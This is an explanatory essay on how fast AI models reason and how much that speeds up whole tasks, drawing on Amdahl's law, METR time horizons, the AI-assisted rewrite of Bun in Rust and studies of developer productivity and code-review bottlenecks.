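The two main ways to get answers sooner are to run the same model on faster hardware, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and to use a smaller model, which has fewer weights to read and fewer layers to run. Only the second affects the quality of the answers. OpenAI did both with Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says that Spark performed strongly on two tests of software engineering, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, in a fraction of the larger model's time. Some of the time was saved because Spark does less by default, making only small, targeted changes to a program and not running tests unless the user asks.

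Whether the smaller model is the better choice depends on whether someone can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose a small model takes one minute per attempt and solves 60% of the problems on a benchmark, while a large one takes five minutes and solves 90%. If an automatic test can detect failures, one can start with the small model and pass only the failures to the large one. The average time is then

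1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 minutes,

which is less than the large model needs alone, and at least as many problems get solved. This is the same arrangement as in SOFAI, where a supervising program calls the slow solver only when necessary. Without a test, the user has to choose between waiting and accepting four times as many wrong answers.

Running the small model repeatedly is less reliable. If its failures are random, it will need 1.7 attempts on average to solve a problem. But if 40% of the problems are beyond its ability, no number of attempts will solve those, however fast it runs.

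### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In April 2023 Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at about 8 tokens a second, almost exactly his figure for human thought. His median forecast for language models in 2030 was five times human speed, or about 42 tokens a second, with an even chance that the true figure would be between 0.5 and 20 times human speed. He also thought operators could reach 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens a second, by paying five times as much for each operation.

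By Steinhardt's measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service runs at about six times human speed, already slightly above his median forecast. Ultrafast runs at about 90 times human speed. Amazon's Ergo, at 2,200 tokens a second, runs at about 260 times, twice the speed he expected at the higher price. The forecast could still be right about ordinary services in 2030, because larger models are slower and developers may use better hardware to run bigger networks instead of faster ones.

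Steinhardt chose a fairly low median because he thought going beyond five times human speed would bring little practical benefit. That made sense when people read most of what models wrote. Epoch AI notes that the old standard was human reading speed, which required only 10 tokens a second. Models now write long chains of thought that nobody reads and exchange many messages with tools before they answer, so users notice delays they wouldn't notice in a chat. Steinhardt was also too optimistic about dividing the work among more ordinary chips. The biggest gains came largely from putting memory closer to the processor, which his cost rule didn't cover.

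### How much faster could it get?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that today's speeds are far below the limit. He cites a programming task that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters finished in 1.5 seconds, generating 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. He wouldn't be surprised if this could be cut to about 10 milliseconds, the time a virtual-reality headset takes to draw a frame.

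He lists ten ways to get there. Some reduce how much the model writes. A programming language designed for language models could express a program in far fewer tokens, and developers could train a model to skip most of its chain of thought or compress it into a few forward passes. Others shrink the model by removing parts of it or merging several layers into one wide layer, which reduces serial depth. The rest concern hardware, including higher clock rates with better cooling, chips with the model built in, and circuits that use light. The most extreme proposal is an automated search that would turn the whole model into an irregular network of logic gates without separate layers.

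Reaching 10 milliseconds would take a 150-fold improvement. The model can write about 2,250 tokens in 1.5 seconds, so the task can't have involved more than that. Taalas's chip, which runs at 17,000 tokens a second, could write that many in 0.13 seconds, about 11 times faster. To gain the remaining factor of 13, the program would have to fit into about 170 tokens. That doesn't seem absurd for a short program in a very compact language. But Taalas gets its speed with a model about a ninth the size, and Gwern presents his total as a guess.

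Many of his improvements would also reduce quality. Removing parts of a model or most of its chain of thought may leave it unable to solve harder problems, and a chain already as short as the problem allows can't be compressed. He suggests compensating by running ten fast copies and picking the best answer, which he thinks could match a model ten times as large. That would again require a reliable way to recognise the best answer, and one that takes less than 10 milliseconds.

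Gwern's argument is stronger as a claim about physics than as a forecast. He doubts that anyone would often need a complicated program within milliseconds, and expects speed to matter most in competition. In automated trading, for example, a firm that is a billionth of a second faster may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape its opponent is about to make, which requires hardly any intelligence.

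## How far does faster reasoning speed up a whole task?

Ultrafast writes up to 14 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service but completed whole tasks only 5.6 to 6.9 times as fast. This is because the parts of a task that don't involve writing take as long as before.

The formula for this effect is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If reasoning takes up a share *p* of the time a task needs, and a machine reasons *s* times as fast, then

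speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a biologist spends 100 days on a project, half of them thinking and half waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast needs half a day for the thinking and the same 50 days for the cells. It finishes in 50.5 days, about twice as fast. If thinking had taken 90 of the 100 days, the machine would finish in 10.9 days, about nine times as fast.

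| Gain on reasoning | Reasoning is 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the time went to writing. If Ultrafast really wrote 14 times as fast in Cerebras's tests, writing took about 88% to 92% of the time on the standard service. Everything else takes more than half the time on Ultrafast, so even instant writing would make these tasks less than twice as fast as they are now.

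Besides work with cells and other experiments, the remaining time in a project can go to long computing runs, waiting for other people to answer or approve something, and checking the result. More processors may shorten a computing run, but they don't shorten the wait for a colleague who is unavailable.

### A year of thinking in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers an extreme case from the anime *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people spend a year in a chamber while a day passes outside. The door stays shut throughout, and they can't communicate with anyone outside.

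He concludes that such a chamber would change surprisingly little. Someone could come out after a few weeks of calendar time with a dozen PhDs, but would have spent their best years in a cell. A researcher whose hard drive fails, or who needs an answer to one email, might have to wait a year for help. Nobody outside can point out an early mistake, so a team could waste the whole year on it. If Google sent its Android programmers in, they would return the next day with a year's worth of changes, which someone would still have to test, review and deliver to customers. Even for computing, the chamber would seldom be worth the trouble, because 365 ordinary servers can do one server's year of work in a day if the work can be divided among them.

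Gwern does find some uses for the chamber. A hedge fund might pay millions for a year's head start on its competitors, since its researchers could take most of what they need with them. Wine and cheese could mature overnight. A fast mind would not have this last use, because it speeds up only its own thinking, while the chamber speeds up everything inside it, including chemistry and biology.

He thinks sceptics forget that, in other respects, a fast machine would be much better off than the people in the chamber. His example is a brain emulation running at 365 times human speed. It doesn't age, stays connected to the internet, and can use the world's power plants, factories and other resources. A web page that takes a second to load would seem to take six minutes, but the emulation could work on something else in the meantime or slow itself down.

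This is a good reply to the claim that a fast machine would have no use for its speed, but the machine wouldn't necessarily finish any particular task 365 times sooner. An emulation that works on a second project while cells grow for the first gets much more done in total, but the first project still can't finish until the cells have grown.

### Can a fast reasoner reorganise the task?

Amdahl's law treats *p* as fixed, but a reasoner with time to spare could reduce the waiting a task involves. Suppose the biologist's 50 days of waiting consist of five ten-day experiments, each chosen based on the results of the one before. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a human could spend 10 days planning, the equivalent of 1,000 days of human thought. If it then found a way to settle the question with two experiments, it would finish in 30 days, which is more than three times as fast as the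 biologist rather than twice as fast.

An AI could also run experiments before knowing whether it needs them. If each experiment has two possible results, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible experiments over the five rounds. A laboratory that ran all 31 at once would wait only ten days. But ten rounds would need 1,023 experiments, and the method fails if a later experiment needs something an earlier one produces, such as a new strain of cells.

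The waits that involve people may be the easiest to remove. Gwern notes that as tools get faster, the people who use them account for a growing share of the remaining time. If the ten days left over in the second example are a person's work, that person now accounts for 92% of the total time. Anyone in a hurry then has a strong reason to automate the person's part too, as soon as a machine can do it slightly better. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where no firm could compete if a person had to approve each trade. He also mentions a downside of removing people, which is that nobody was approving trades while the trading firm Knight Capital's program was losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

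So *p* isn't fixed, and a calculation based on how people currently divide their time will tend to underestimate what a fast reasoner could do. How much it underestimates depends on the task, because more thought can't always replace an experiment, and removing a check saves time but risks letting mistakes through.

### What a time horizon measures

We can avoid guessing at *p* by timing people and models on the same tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has timed skilled people on many of its software tasks. It publishes a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. This means that the model has an even chance at a task that would take a person nearly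 five hours. Readers often misread the figure as how long the model can work alone, a mistake that METR (2026) addresses in a note on the limitations of the method.

The horizon doesn't measure throughput either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

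METR reports that AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It gives no exact times because they vary greatly with which company runs the model and how the agent is set up. Agents write code faster than people, but their advantage is largely due to taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up.

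"Several times faster" leaves out the tasks on which agents fail. Suppose a person needs two hours for a task, and a model needs half an hour but succeeds only half the time. If someone can recognise a failure instantly and then does the task by hand, the average is

0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 hours,

which saves half an hour. If checking takes half an hour, the average is two hours and the model saves nothing, even though it works four times as fast. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, and METR says that a professional who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

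METR therefore warns against converting time horizons directly into estimates of how much faster research would go. Such an estimate would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model, checking its work and doing the rest of the work themselves. A model with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but each may take longer because the model's mistakes are more complicated.

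Other researchers have timed people working with and without AI, so their results include this human time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which programmers completed isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. In a 2025 trial, however, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how people would do with current tools, but it shows that a tool that writes quickly can still make the whole task slower.

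### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how many copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. They translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the model 33 times as fast in calendar time.

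At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Together they wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Over the whole project they produced 690 million tokens, which is

690,000,000 / (11 × 86,400 s) ≈ 726 tokens per second.

If 64 copies ran throughout, each averaged about 11 tokens a second, far below the 68 that customers of Claude Fable 5 could get in August. Much of that difference was presumably time spent reading code or waiting for other programs. A single copy writing at 68 tokens a second without a break would have needed 117 days. So the project was quick because of the copies' combined output, and no single copy had to be especially fast. One copy running at 750 tokens a second could have written the same amount in 10.6 days by doing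 one after another the jobs that slower copies would share.

The work was easy to share because Bun consisted of 1,448 files, most of which could be translated separately. At first, though, the copies disrupted each other by running commands that affected all their files. Translation took about two days, after which none of the code worked. Fixing about 1,600 errors that stopped it from compiling took another 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Most of the remaining time went on passing Bun's tests and cleaning up the code. Some of the tests took over a minute each, and the machine crashed several times. If translation had been instant, the project would still have taken about nine days.

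The 11 days also ended when Sumner merged the new code into the main version, before its general release. On 19 July, more than two months after the merge, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the latest regular release of Bun was still the one from 12 May. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was already using the Rust version, in releases from 17 June onward. After the merge, Sumner's team went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced.

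Sumner works for Anthropic, and nobody had three engineers do the same job for comparison. He says the realistic alternative was not to rewrite Bun at all. The task also suited the model unusually well, because the old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and tests with over a million checks could show whether it did. Few projects start with such a complete way to detect errors. Sumner still spent most of the 11 days monitoring the process, but he didn't have to read a million lines of code.

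### When writing outpaces review

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging them. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for general trends, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months.

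The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came with continued use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates. The company also set no limit on AI spending, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

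Reviewers became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded roughly as Gwern would predict, by handing much of the checking to machines. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is encouraging, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

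Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work further towards the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the estimated combined effects of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own:

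| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An MIT Sloan article quotes a professor there describing developers who now do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". If Amdahl's law fully explained the gap between such claims and the 30% rise in releases, the work that AI speeds up would previously have taken only about a quarter of the time spent on each release.

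Demirer and colleagues use a related model from economics, in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In the standard form of such a model, if the code entering a stage increases *s* times while human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

(1 − *a* + *a*/*s*³)^(−1/3),

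where *a* is the weight of the code in that stage. With a weight of one half, chosen here for illustration, twice as much code gives 21% more output and unlimited code gives only 26% more. Amdahl's law has the same form without the cubes, and would give 33% and 100%. It is more generous because someone who finishes writing early can use the time saved for the next stage, while this model holds human effort at each stage constant.

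Human bottlenecks could plausibly explain the pattern, but there may be other explanations. Lines of code are a poor measure of work if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. The apps may have been worse, or people may take time to find them.

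The main figures in both studies measure throughput, or how much each developer produced over a period, not serial speed. A developer can have several agents working at once or start a second job while waiting for the first, so a 1.46-fold increase in pull requests doesn't mean that developers finished individual changes sooner. He and colleagues also timed individual pull requests and found that the average review took roughly 12% longer after a developer adopted AI.

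AI research involves a lot of programming, but also long computing runs that a model can't shorten by writing faster. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross Anthropic's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. This is a developer's assessment of its own model, and it doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration.
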